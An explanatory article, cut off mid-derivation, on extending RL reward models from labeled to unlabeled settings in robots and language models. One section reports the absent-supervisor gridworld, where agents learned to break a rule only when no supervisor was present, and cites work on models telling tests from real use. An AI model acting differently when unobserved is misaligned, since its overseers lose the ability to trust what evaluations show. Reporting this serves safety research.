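# Extending a learned reward from labeled conditions to unlabeled ones

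## Rewards that can be seen only in some conditions

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward that scores how well it is doing, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In many applications people can measure the reward only in a few prepared settings, while the agent gathers most of its experience elsewhere. Extending a learned reward means using those measurements to predict the reward in the other settings. The problem arises in robotics and in training large language models.

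A robot arm is learning to put a mug on a shelf. In the laboratory, cameras around the bench track markers on the mug, so the reward can be the negative of the distance between the mug and its place on the shelf. The team then wants the arm to work in people's homes, where there are no tracking cameras and the arm has only its own camera and the sensors in its joints. It can still practise there and record its attempts, but nothing computes the distance, so it gets no reward. The laboratory is a *labeled condition*, a setting in which someone can observe the true reward or a human judgment of it. The homes are *unlabeled conditions*, where the agent can act and collect experience but gets no reward.

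Real laboratories work much like this. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists extra sensors among the usual sources of reward on physical robots, such as a motion-capture system that measured how fast a four-legged robot walked. In simulation a reward is easy to write because the program already knows where every object is. On a real robot, according to *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), engineers had to build a vision system, devise task-specific rules for computing the reward from pixels, or instrument every environment, and much of that was tedious manual work. Some recent methods still depend on tracking. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025), a small arm picks up a piece of candy using only the candy's starting position and the arm's joint angles. During training, a depth camera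 also supplies the candy's live position as an extra signal. The method in *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) needs motion capture even at deployment, to tell the policy where the object is.

### The vocabulary

A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as the positions of the mug and the arm. An *action* is what the agent does next, here a command to the motors. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, usually by assigning a probability to each possible action. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards along it, often with later rewards counting for less. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of the possible states and actions, the dynamics (how likely each next state is, given only the current state and action) and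 the reward function.

With these pieces one can write down how likely a trajectory $\tau$ is under a policy $\pi$:

$$\Pr(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0)\;\times\;\pi(a_0\mid s_0)\,p(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)\;\times\;\pi(a_1\mid s_1)\,p(s_2\mid s_1,a_1)\;\times\;\cdots$$

Here $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $p$ the dynamics. Each step contributes one factor for the policy's choice of action and one for the resulting transition. The reward does not appear in the product, so an agent could collect trajectories in a kitchen for years and learn how mugs fall without learning whether dropping one lowers the reward.

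Some agents can observe their reward in every condition. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces RL with a thermostat that earns a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. The thermostat can determine this reward with its own sensor wherever it is used. A reward based on the mug's position is different because the mug is outside the robot. Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* that rewards in practice often depend on outside information, such as the poses of all the objects in a room or, for a dialogue system, the user's happiness.

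Finn and colleagues argued that most RL methods do not learn from signals as sparse and remote as pain and hunger, even though animals seem to manage on them and an agent could receive such basic rewards in any conditions. Most of these methods' successes had come where detailed feedback was readily available, as with the score in a video game.

A *reward model* is a function trained to predict the reward of a state, action, trajectory or response. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (inverse RL) reverses the usual problem by inferring a reward that would explain behaviour assumed to be good.

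### The formal problem

Finn and colleagues, whose paper appeared at a conference in 2017, start from a distribution $p(\mathcal{M})$ over MDPs. Each MDP in it is a tuple $\mathcal{M}_i = (S, A, T, R)$ of states, actions, dynamics (now written $T$) and reward, and the reward function $R$ is the same in all of them. From this distribution come two sets, a labeled set $L$ and an unlabeled set $U$. The agent may collect experience in both but can evaluate $R$ only in $L$. The aim is the policy $\pi$ for which this average is largest:

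$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim p(\mathcal{M})}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim(\pi,\mathcal{M})}\big[R(s_0,a_0)+R(s_1,a_1)+\cdots+R(s_H,a_H)\big]\Big]$$

The inner average is over the trajectories $\tau$ that the policy produces in one MDP, the outer average is over the MDPs, and $H$ is the last step of an attempt. The agent should maximize its total reward, averaged over all the MDPs that the distribution can produce, including those in which it never sees a reward. The paper's example is a car that learns on closed courses, where someone can score the driving, and must then drive on highways and city streets. Driving well on only one road or in one city adds little to the average.

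In this set-up, the agent has few labeled settings but can gather as much experience in them as it likes. The mug robot could practise in its laboratory for a year, but the premise is that this would not be enough, because the laboratory has only one bench and a handful of mugs. A reward is also less informative than a label in ordinary supervised learning, such as the label on a photograph, because it measures how good the agent's attempt was without giving the right answer.

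Paul Christiano had proposed the problem earlier, in an informal 2016 essay, as had *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). In the paper's version, the agent sees its reward on a small fraction of timesteps or episodes, which are either chosen at random or requested by the agent. The paper suggests a first experiment in which the agent sees its reward on a random 10% of episodes of a simple control task. This is easier than the robot's problem, because episodes chosen at random are a fair sample of the rest.

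Finn and colleagues make a similar assumption, that $L$ and $U$ come from the same distribution, and they explicitly set aside "large, systematic domain shift". Under this assumption, a reward model that predicts well in enough labeled settings should also predict well, on average, in the unlabeled ones, and each additional labeled setting helps. Most practical cases break the assumption. For example, a team builds a laboratory kitchen with tracking cameras and a clear bench, which make the reward measurable there but are missing from homes. Adding more laboratories of the same design would not reduce this difference.

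Even the experiments in the 2016 paper are hard to reconcile with the assumption that labeled and unlabeled settings come from one distribution, because the unlabeled range was wider by design. In one simulated task, a robot must get around an obstacle of height 0.2 in the labeled setting and 0.5 in the unlabeled one. In another, the mass of a two-link arm goes up to $7\times10^{1}$ with rewards and $7\times10^{3}$ without. Some later work still makes the single-distribution assumption. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a small dataset with rewards and a large one without, both from a single MDP. In other set-ups, the inputs, the dynamics or the reward itself may differ between conditions, and a method that handles one of these changes may be useless for another.

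### Labels that are comparisons

The labels so far have been numbers, but for many tasks nobody can write down a number, though a person can say which of two attempts is better. That choice is a preference label, and the usual way to turn such labels into a reward is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. It assumes that each option has a hidden score $R$, and that a person prefers option $a_1$ to option $a_0$ in situation $s$ with probability $\sigma(R(s,a_1)-R(s,a_0))$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead about 73% and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(R(s,a_{\text{chosen}})-R(s,a_{\text{rejected}}))$. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score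 doesn't change them. If people only compare options within the same situation, the constant can even vary between situations without affecting how well the model fits the labels.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated locomotion without access to the reward function, using human comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. Developers of language models adopted the approach as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually the state is a prompt, the action is the complete response, and the episode then ends.

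*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes a process in which developers first fine-tune a language model to imitate example responses. They sample pairs of responses from this early model, people pick the better of each pair, and a reward model learns from the choices. RL then trains the language model to get high scores from the reward model. As training goes on, its responses look less and less like the ones people judged. The predicted reward keeps rising while quality, as a human would judge it, stalls or falls, a problem called *over-optimisation*.

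The early model's responses are the labeled condition, and the later model's responses are the unlabeled one. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, write the mismatch as two distributions. The labels come from $\rho_{\text{label}}(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is a response from an earlier model or a mixture of earlier models. The reward model then has to score responses drawn from $\rho(x)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The same-distribution assumption can fail in both factors, because the prompts may differ and the responses come from another model. In the robot example, the kitchen stays the same while the arm trains, but here training moves the unlabeled condition away from the labels. Developers usually slow this drift with a penalty on how far the trained model departs from its starting point.

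More labels of the same kind may not fix this. Ackermann and colleagues show that standard RLHF need not find the best policy, even with unlimited comparisons of the early model's responses. Their argument assumes that the reward model cannot represent human judgment exactly, which is surely true in practice. Training therefore produces the reward model that best fits the early responses, while a different one would better fit the later responses.

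### Three ways to proceed

The easiest approach is to train a policy in the labeled conditions and then use it in the unlabeled ones. Finn and colleagues describe this as the standard paradigm in RL. It requires no reward in the new settings, but it also makes no use of the agent's experience there, and the policy is shaped by the conditions it was trained in. In one of their tasks, a simulated cheetah-like robot jumps a wall that is 0.2 metres high in the labeled setting and 0.5 metres high in the unlabeled one. The jump that clears the low wall may well fall short at the high one, even though the goal is the same.

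A team can instead fit a reward model to the labels by ordinary supervised learning, then keep training the agent in the unlabeled conditions on the predicted reward. Finn and colleagues report that this often beats keeping the policy learned in the labeled conditions, although it did much worse in their obstacle task. They explain the successes by arguing that a reward function generalises more readily because it is separate from the rest of the MDP. The predictions can be wrong in states that the labeled data never contained, because nothing in the training corrects them there. In robotics, according to *RoboReward* (2026), earlier work typically trained one reward model for one robot set-up. *RoboReward* tests 22 vision-language models, which take in images and text, as general reward models across many tasks and robot bodies.

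A variant of this option uses an easily obtained signal that is available in every condition and checks it against the scarce labels. Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot whose true reward is a detailed human inspection. The robot might learn that asking "is the room clean?" predicts the result of the inspection, and later that checking for visible dirt predicts it nearly as well. *TraPO* (2025) applies a similar idea to reasoning in language models. Problems with known answers get a true reward, and the others get one based on the model's self-consistency. The reported performance comes close to full supervision with 10% of the labels. The approach depends on the signal still tracking the reward where there are no labels to check it.

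The remaining option is inverse RL, which infers the reward from behaviour. The behaviour usually comes from people demonstrating the task, but Finn and colleagues used the agent's own successful runs in the labeled conditions. Inverse RL helps when even the laboratory has no adequate reward. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026), a robot arm moves a small block, and the physical set-up cannot supply a dense reward, meaning one that gives feedback throughout the attempt. The learner had ten demonstrations, totalling 1,025 recorded steps. An operator stood by to label progress for RLPD, a comparison method that needs rewards, but RLPD never touched the block within the allotted practice and so rarely earned any reward.

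Different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A person who carries a mug to a shelf beside the window might care about the shelf, the window or keeping the mug upright, and in a laboratory with one shelf and one window the demonstrations look the same in each case. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) attributes the frequent failure of demonstration-trained rewards in new environments to this sort of confusion, in which the reward reflects correlations peculiar to the training data and misses what the person intended.

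A reward model, whether fitted to labels or inferred from demonstrations, can be used in a new setting only if its inputs are available there. A model that takes a mug's tracked coordinates as input cannot score anything in a kitchen without tracking cameras, however well it has learned the goal.

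## Choosing what the reward model can see after deployment

When the mug robot moves from the laboratory to a home, it loses its reward and the tracked positions used to compute it. The training algorithm may also have used those positions as input to a *critic*, a network that predicts how much reward the agent will go on to collect and so helps to judge its actions. In that case, the critic loses its input as well.

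Losing sensors that were used only to compute the reward usually doesn't matter if the policy has stopped changing, because the policy can turn camera images and joint readings into motor commands without a reward. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, describe robots that learned to fold clothes, open doors and handle fluids with the help of thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers. A team can remove that equipment once training ends. But a robot that keeps learning in the home needs a reward for every policy update, and that reward has to come from sensors that are still there.

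### Information that exists only in training

An input that is available in training but missing afterwards is *privileged information*. The idea comes from work on classification. Vladimir Vapnik introduced it in a 2006 book afterword as learning with "hidden information", and Vashist and Vapnik (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, developed it under its present name. Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, a set of slides on that work, gives a medical example in which a program must predict from a patient's current symptoms how a treatment will turn out after a year. The records of past patients also show how their symptoms developed over three months. The program can use these records while it learns, even though a new patient has none. Each training example is a triple $(x, x^*, y)$ of ordinary input, privileged input and label, and the finished rule takes only $x$.

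An input that is available only during training can still help a model learn from fewer examples. Vapnik's method, SVM+, builds on the support vector machine, which separates two classes with a boundary and tries to keep a wide margin on either side of it. When the classes overlap, the machine must also estimate a "slack" for each training example, which is how far that example violates the margin. SVM+ predicts the slack from the privileged information, so in the medical case the three-month records could indicate which patients were hard to classify. According to *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (2014), the gap between an ordinary support vector machine and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ examples. With known slacks it could shrink in proportion to $1/N$, so 100 examples might be as useful as 10,000 without them. This is the ideal case, since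 privileged information only approximates the slacks. *Machine learning with minimal use of quantum computers* (2026) applies the method to features that a quantum computer produces during training, and an ordinary computer does the classifying afterwards.

Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, applied the same division to a physical robot. During training they put each object in one of several known positions, so the full state was available. Simple controllers learned each task from the full state, and a neural network then learned to produce similar motor commands from camera images and joint readings. The team also used the known positions to compute the cost (a reward with the sign reversed), such as the distance between an object in the gripper and its target. At test time the network needed no position data and could handle object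 positions that weren't used in training.

A simulator makes this easier because it always has the full state. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) gave the critic the full state but gave the actor, which is the policy, only rendered images. They also computed the reward from the state, giving it when the object was within a small distance of the goal. They varied textures, lighting and camera position in the simulator, then ran the actor, without the critic or the reward, on a real arm that had to pick up, push and move a block. The actor had no training on real-world data.

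This early version had a flaw, which Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, trace through later work. When an actor can't observe the full state, its actions depend on what it has observed so far. Two attempts can reach the same state by different routes and then continue differently, so the state alone has no single expected return. The repair is to give the critic the actor's history of observations and actions as well. Ebi and colleagues proved that the critic can then also take any signal $i$ that depends on the state, such as the position of one object, without biasing the actor's training. If $Q^\pi(h,i,a)$ is the expected return of action $a$ after history $h$ when the signal is $i$, then

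$$\mathbb{E}_{i\mid h}\big[Q^\pi(h,i,a)\big] = Q^\pi(h,a)$$

The actor's choice depends only on $h$, so the signal averages out of its updates, although it can make them less noisy. A learned critic only approximates $Q^\pi$, so the guarantee is looser in practice. In their experiments, well-chosen partial signals matched or beat the full state. They suggest choosing a signal either before training, with a statistical test of dependence, or afterwards, by checking whether it improved the critic's predictions. The candy-picking arm, which used a depth camera only during training, is a recent example on real hardware.

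### Inputs for a reward model that has to keep working

None of this provides a reward where one is missing. A critic learns from rewards, and if training continues in a home, the critic will need both a reward and its privileged inputs there.

The same method does work for the reward model. In the laboratory, the team records the tracked positions and the images from the robot's own camera at the same time. It computes the reward from the positions and trains a model to predict that reward from the camera images and joint readings. The tracked positions are then needed only to make the labels. Pretrained robot reward models, covered in a later section, also take images as input.

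However, the robot's sensors may miss something that the tracking cameras caught. A model that minimises squared error will predict the average true reward of all the situations that produce the same sensor readings. Suppose the gripper sometimes hides the mug from the robot's camera. In the laboratory, the hidden mug is on the shelf half of the time, for a reward of 0, and 20 centimetres away the other half, for a reward of −0.2. The model predicts −0.1 in both cases. In a home with an awkward shelf, the hidden mug may be in place only one time in ten. The right average would then be −0.18, but the model still predicts −0.1, even though the rule that turns distance into reward hasn't changed. A second camera on the wrist might fix this more cheaply than a better model would.

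### Policies that need rewards in order to act

A frozen policy can generally do without its reward, but Vamplew and Foale found an exception involving agents with several objectives. Each reward for these agents is a list of numbers, one per objective. A *utility function*, which needn't be a plain sum, combines the total for each objective into a single score. In their example, the score is the smaller of two totals, which makes the agent treat the objectives fairly.

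The agent takes two steps. In the first, one objective gets 4 and the other gets 0, with equal odds either way. In the second, the agent chooses which objective gets another 4. If it has a record of the first reward, it can choose the objective that got 0 and score 4 every time. Without the record, it can only guess. Half of the time one objective ends up with 8 and the other with 0, which scores 0, so the average score is 2.

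If two situations differ only in how much reward the agent has already received, the policy needs the running total of past rewards as an input to tell them apart. Researchers call the state plus this total an *augmented state*. A policy that uses one needs rewards for as long as it acts, even after it stops learning. If the reward sensors break, the policy can no longer do what it learned to do, even if the rest of the robot works.

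Vamplew and Foale propose training a reward model while true rewards are available and using its predictions after deployment. This is ordinary supervised learning, which is much easier than inferring a reward from demonstrations or preferences. They add that the policy should also train on the predictions, and they extend the example to show why. The agent can now choose between the random first step and a safe route that gives 3 to each objective. With true rewards, the random step is better because it leads to a score of 4. However, the reward model can only predict the average result of that step, which is 2 for each objective. A policy trained on true rewards would take the random step, reach a running total of 2 and 2 that did not occur in training, and then choose wrongly half of the time, for an average score of 2. A policy trained on the predictions would take the safe route and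 score 3.

A better model can't recover the missing point, because the agent's observations don't show which objective got the first 4. Vamplew and Foale support the proposal with these small worked examples and did not test it on a robot.

### Adapting without any reward

A team can also stop estimating the reward and let the agent adapt to its new surroundings through another training signal. *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation During Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir and colleagues, 2020) splits the policy network into a feature extractor and a controller that turns the features into actions. A third part uses the same features for a side task whose correct answers are available without human labeling. For robot control, the side task is to predict, from images before and after a movement, which command caused it. The robot records its own commands, so it can check its predictions anywhere.

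During training the whole network minimises $J(\theta_a,\theta_e) + \alpha L(\theta_s,\theta_e)$, where $J$ is the usual RL objective written as a loss, $L$ is the error on the side task and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. After deployment there is no reward and so no $J$. At each timestep the agent takes one gradient step on $L$ alone:

$$\theta_e \leftarrow \theta_e - \nabla_{\theta_e} L(s_t;\theta_s,\theta_e)$$

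It updates $\theta_s$ in the same way and leaves the controller $\theta_a$ as it was.

Hansen and colleagues trained an arm in simulation to push a cube onto a red disc, then tested it on a real table covered with a patterned cloth, which looked different and added a lot of friction. The arm succeeded in 88% of 25 runs with adaptation, compared with 64% for the same network without it. Across all their tests, adaptation helped in 31 of 36 environments.

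The method keeps the features useful when the surroundings change, but the robot can't learn anything about the goal from it, because the update contains no information about the goal. If the household wants its mugs on hooks, the robot will go on putting them on the shelf. Results also depend heavily on the choice of side task. In a maze-navigation game, adapting by predicting commands lowered the return in all four test mazes, from 239 to −460 in the maze with new lighting. Adapting by predicting how far an image had been rotated raised the return in all four, though the averages were noisy. Hansen and colleagues could detect the drop because they had the true reward for evaluation. They acknowledge that a team without it would have to rely on prior knowledge to pick the side task. Such a team might not notice a bad choice.

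Some agents periodically return to scored conditions, as an office robot might if it practised at night and worked by day. In *How Should an Agent Practice?*, Rajendran, Lewis and colleagues (2020) alternated unscored practice with scored "matches" and had the agent learn a reward for practice. After each practice period, the algorithm adjusted this reward to make practice more useful in matches. In one test, the agent earned a point for each load of trash it carried along a corridor to a bin. At the start, the learned reward was high near the bin. After 200 matches, the agent could reliably deliver one load, and the reward was highest at the opposite end of the corridor, where the agent would find the next load. Practice also improved match results in versions of Pong and Pac-Man. But because the learned reward changes as the agent improves, it is useful only for training and can't be used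 to check whether the agent is doing its job.

### Deployed systems that still get feedback

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many systems still receive a reward signal after deployment, a setting they call *measurable deployment*, and that these systems should never stop learning. One of their examples is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to software developers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its reward depends on what developers do with the suggestions, and its makers update the model from fresh data in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. The updated system showed 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. At the ride-hailing company Lyft, a matching system that learns from the outcomes of its own matches increased annual revenue by over $30 million.

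They are right about these systems. In both, the business already records something close to what it wants, so the reward takes almost no effort to collect. (It is still imperfect, since an accepted suggestion can contain a bug.) Their third case, robots that move from a simulator to the physical world, fits less well. Friction, wear and sensor delays are good reasons for a robot to keep learning, but its reward came from the simulator. A mug robot gets no record of acceptances unless someone in the house presses a button each time.

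### When the agent can tell whether anyone is scoring it

An agent's observations may reveal whether its reward is switched on. In the practice-and-match set-up, the agent receives a flag that distinguishes practice from matches because it is meant to behave differently in practice. Such information becomes a problem when people want the same behaviour in both conditions.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this, the *absent supervisor* environment. The agent moves around a grid towards a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point for each step. A yellow tile lies on the short path, and the agent loses 30 points for stepping on it only if a supervisor is present. A coin flip at the start of each episode decides whether the supervisor is present, and the agent observes the result. The designers wanted the agent to take the long path every time,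 so a hidden performance score deducts the 30 points for stepping on the tile whether or not the supervisor is present.

They trained two then-recent RL algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent. That path earned more reward in those episodes, so neither algorithm had malfunctioned. Language models can often make a similar distinction. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that 12 models separated test transcripts from real-use ones with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the models act on the difference.

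Leike and colleagues suggested several remedies without testing them. Training could penalise any statistical dependence between the agent's actions and the supervisor's presence. Supervisors could inspect at random, so that the agent always has a reason to behave, but this works only if it can't detect an inspection. They also suggested a learned reward model, which could "extend the supervisor's will in their absence" if it generalised to new states.

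Whether the reward model would help depends on its inputs and on how the team treats the unsupervised episodes. If the inputs include the supervisor's presence, the model that best fits all the recorded rewards subtracts 30 points only when the supervisor is there, which recreates the original problem. If the team removes that input but keeps the unsupervised episodes as examples of zero penalty, the model will learn the average penalty, about 15 points. It learns the full 30 only if the team treats those episodes as unlabeled. A monitored MDP makes this explicit by including a separate process that determines whether the agent sees its reward. Outside a gridworld, the supervisor's presence is rarely a single input that a team can delete. If every labeled image in the mug laboratory shows the tracking cameras in the background, the team can't tell from the labels whether the reward depends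 on the cameras.

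## Finding out what has changed: inputs, dynamics or the reward itself

Suppose a robot sorting household waste earns +1 for binning a plastic item, −1 for binning a glass item, and 0 for leaving an item on the counter. In the laboratory, 90% of the items are plastic and the rest are glass, so a robot that bins everything averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per item. In a home where 30% of the items are plastic, it averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The reward rule is the same in both places, and the whole drop comes from the larger share of glass.

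This is *covariate shift*. The distribution of the input $x$, here the material, differs between the two conditions, while $p(r\mid x)$, the distribution of the reward $r$ given the input, stays the same. Under *concept shift*, $p(r\mid x)$ differs. Suppose the owner of the home wants to reuse plastic containers. Every binning now earns −1, so the robot that bins everything averages −1. Under *dynamics shift*, the same action in the same state leads to a different outcome. For example, the bottles in the home may be wet and slip out of a grip that held them in the laboratory.

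A reward model trained on the laboratory's labels learns to score plastic +1 and glass −1. In a home that throws plastic away, those scores are right for every item, and a robot trained on them will bin only the plastic and earn 0.3 per item. In a home that keeps plastic, the robot will do the same and lose 0.3 per item, which is worse than leaving everything on the counter. The reward model will still predict a gain of 0.3.

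### What a team can find out without rewards

The robot would record the same items, images and movements in both homes. The homes differ only in their rewards, which nobody recorded, so no analysis of the unlabeled data can tell them apart. To detect concept shift, the team needs new labels or information from outside the data, such as the owner's answer to a question.

Covariate shift is easier to find. The team can mix equal numbers of laboratory and home items and train a classifier to predict where each one came from. If material is the only input, the most accurate classifier labels plastic "laboratory" and glass "home". It is right for 90% of the laboratory items and 70% of the home items, or 80% overall, compared with 50% for random guessing. It scores 80% in both homes, whatever the owner wants done with plastic. In a home where 90% of the items are plastic and the owner keeps the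 plastic, the classifier would do no better than chance, but the reward model would be wrong about nine items in ten.

A high score doesn't show that the difference matters, either, because a classifier that uses camera images could tell the two sets apart by the wallpaper.

The team can also detect a dynamics shift without reward labels, because the robot records its commands and what happened next. They can train a model on laboratory data to predict the next state, then test the model on data from the home. Large errors in familiar states after familiar commands suggest that the dynamics have changed.

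These tests can miss a change if they use too little of the data. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that begins 70% of its episodes on the left, with a camera that correctly shows which side it is on. Then the share of episodes that begin on the left falls to 30%, and at the same time the camera image is mirrored. The first image still shows the agent on the left in 70% of episodes, so a classifier trained on first images would not detect the change. Once the agent moves, its movements appear mirrored, which can reveal the change.

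### Five places where a change can start

Wibowo and colleagues break one step of interaction into five factors. With $s$ for the state, $o$ for the observation, $a$ for the action, $s'$ for the next state and $r$ for the reward,

$$p(s,o,a,s',r)=p(s)\;p(o\mid s)\;p(a\mid s,o)\;p(s'\mid s,a)\;p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

A shift occurs when at least one of five factors changes: the distribution of initial states, the observation mechanism, the way the policy runs (which numerical rounding can change), the transition dynamics or the reward mechanism.

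Only the last factor contains the reward rule. If a reward model takes $s$, $a$ and $s'$ as its inputs, a change in any other factor can alter how often each input occurs but not the right answer for that input. If the model has fewer inputs, the right answer can change too. Suppose the robot throws items at the bin and earns +1 when one lands inside. In the laboratory 95% of a certain kind of throw land in the bin, but with a worn gripper in the home only 60% do. A model that predicts the reward from the scene and the motor command will keep predicting 0.95, which is an error caused by concept shift even though the reward rule is unchanged. A model that also receives the item's landing position will be right in both places. The mug hidden behind the gripper, in the previous section, was a similar case, because the average reward for the same camera image changed while the distance rule stayed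 the same.

Wibowo and colleagues tested the effect of each kind of change in a 30-by-30 gridworld with ten obstacles and a target. They trained three standard RL algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, for 250 episodes, then changed one factor and trained for another 150. The table gives the success rate, averaged over five runs, for the 50 episodes before the change and the 150 after it.

| Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
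|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Agent starts from another side | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Agent's view is offset by one cell | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Obstacles start to move | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Rewards take new values | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Policy's outputs are rounded | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The size of a drop in performance is a poor guide to its cause. Moving obstacles hurt PPO more than any other change, but DQN still performed fairly well with them. A2C ended up at about 0.6 after three separate changes to its view, the obstacles and the rewards. Results also varied a lot between runs. Wibowo and colleagues leave identifying an unknown cause from data to future work.

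The experiment is easier than a real unlabeled condition in two ways. The agents still received rewards after the change, so they could relearn. The new rewards also differed only in their amounts, with the same target and obstacles, whereas the owner who keeps plastic has reversed the sign of a reward.

### What the bin is for

Whether a change counts as concept shift depends on the reward model's inputs. Suppose the team adds a variable $z$ for the bin's purpose, since some homes use it for all rubbish and others only for things that nobody wants to reuse. Binning plastic always earns +1 under the first use and −1 under the second. The laboratory and the home now differ only in how often each value of $z$ occurs, so the apparent concept shift has become covariate shift.

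The team still can't solve the problem with its existing labels, because none come from the second kind of bin. It must collect labels from such bins, and the robot must then find out which kind it is facing, perhaps by asking. Amin and colleagues use a language model to infer a comparable variable, the person's intent, from demonstrations.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such a variable *hidden context*, meaning information that affects people's judgments but is not an input to the reward model. In its example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which hurts the students who need it.

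They proved what happens when a reward model learns from unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs under the usual Bradley-Terry loss. It ranks the options by their *Borda count*, a quantity that also gives its name to a voting rule:

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of options and $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers $a$ to $b$. The count depends on how many people prefer an option, not on how strongly they prefer it.

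Suppose 80% of the customers value essay advice at 1 and grant information at 0, while the other 20% value them at 1 and 10. Grant information has the higher average value, 2 compared with 1, but 80% of the raters choose the essay advice, so the model ranks it higher. Now suppose the company offers the chatbot at a school where 80% of the students have low incomes. The prompts and responses are the same, but most students would choose the grant information, and the model still ranks the essay advice higher. If family income were an input to the model, this would be covariate shift, because only the proportions of students at each income level have changed.

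A team can look for hidden context in its labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. Their data combined comparisons from raters told to prefer helpful answers with comparisons from raters told to prefer answers that refused harmful requests. The data did not identify which instruction each rater had followed, but the model's predictions were highly uncertain where the two instructions conflicted. This method only finds disagreement among the people who supplied the labels. If everyone who labeled items in the laboratory throws plastic away, the method will find no disagreement about plastic.

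Knowing that people disagree also doesn't tell us which preference applies to the current user. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) proposed making the context explicit, by stating it or inferring it. In *EVALUESTEER* (2025), reward models predicted users' choices better when they received a description of the user's values or preferred style, but the best setting was over 25% below the oracle level. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) tested how well small models adapt to people with unfamiliar preferences. Models that learned only from people's choices did well on familiar preferences and much worse on unfamiliar ones. Models that also learned from how long people took to choose adapted far better.

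The hidden context can also vary within one person. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters often form a judgment on the spot when a question is new to them, and that these judgments may not carry over to another context. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the conditions in which people label can change what they reward. Recruiting more raters won't average out this effect if they all work in the same conditions.

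### Shift that the agent causes by improving

The laboratory and the home differ before training starts, and training adds another difference. A sorting robot at first picks up whatever lies on top of the pile, but as it improves it digs for plastic and pulls out crushed, dirty pots that the labelers hardly ever scored. Wibowo and colleagues don't count this as a shift, because all five factors are unchanged and only the policy's parameters have changed. For the reward model it is still covariate shift, since the mix of items it has to score is different. Ackermann and colleagues studied the same kind of shift in language models, whose responses drift away from the labeled ones during training.

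Unlike most covariate shift, this kind leads towards the reward model's mistakes, because training moves the policy towards whatever the model scores highly. If the model overrates dirty pots, the robot will seek them out.

Developers of language models can measure precisely how the distribution of responses has shifted. The early and current models both assign a probability to every response, so the ratio of the current probability to the early one shows how much more common the response has become. Ackermann and colleagues use this ratio to correct the reward model, assuming that people would judge a given pair of responses the same way whichever model wrote it. If the raters or their instructions have changed, there is also concept shift, which the ratio does not measure.

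### When covariate shift needs no correction

A reward model can survive covariate shift untouched if it is *well specified*, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true $p(r\mid x)$ for every input. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that ordinary training is then the best choice in the limit of many labels. To see why, write the expected loss under an input distribution $p$ as

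$$R_p(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{r\mid x}\big[-\log q_\theta(r\mid x)\big]\Big]$$

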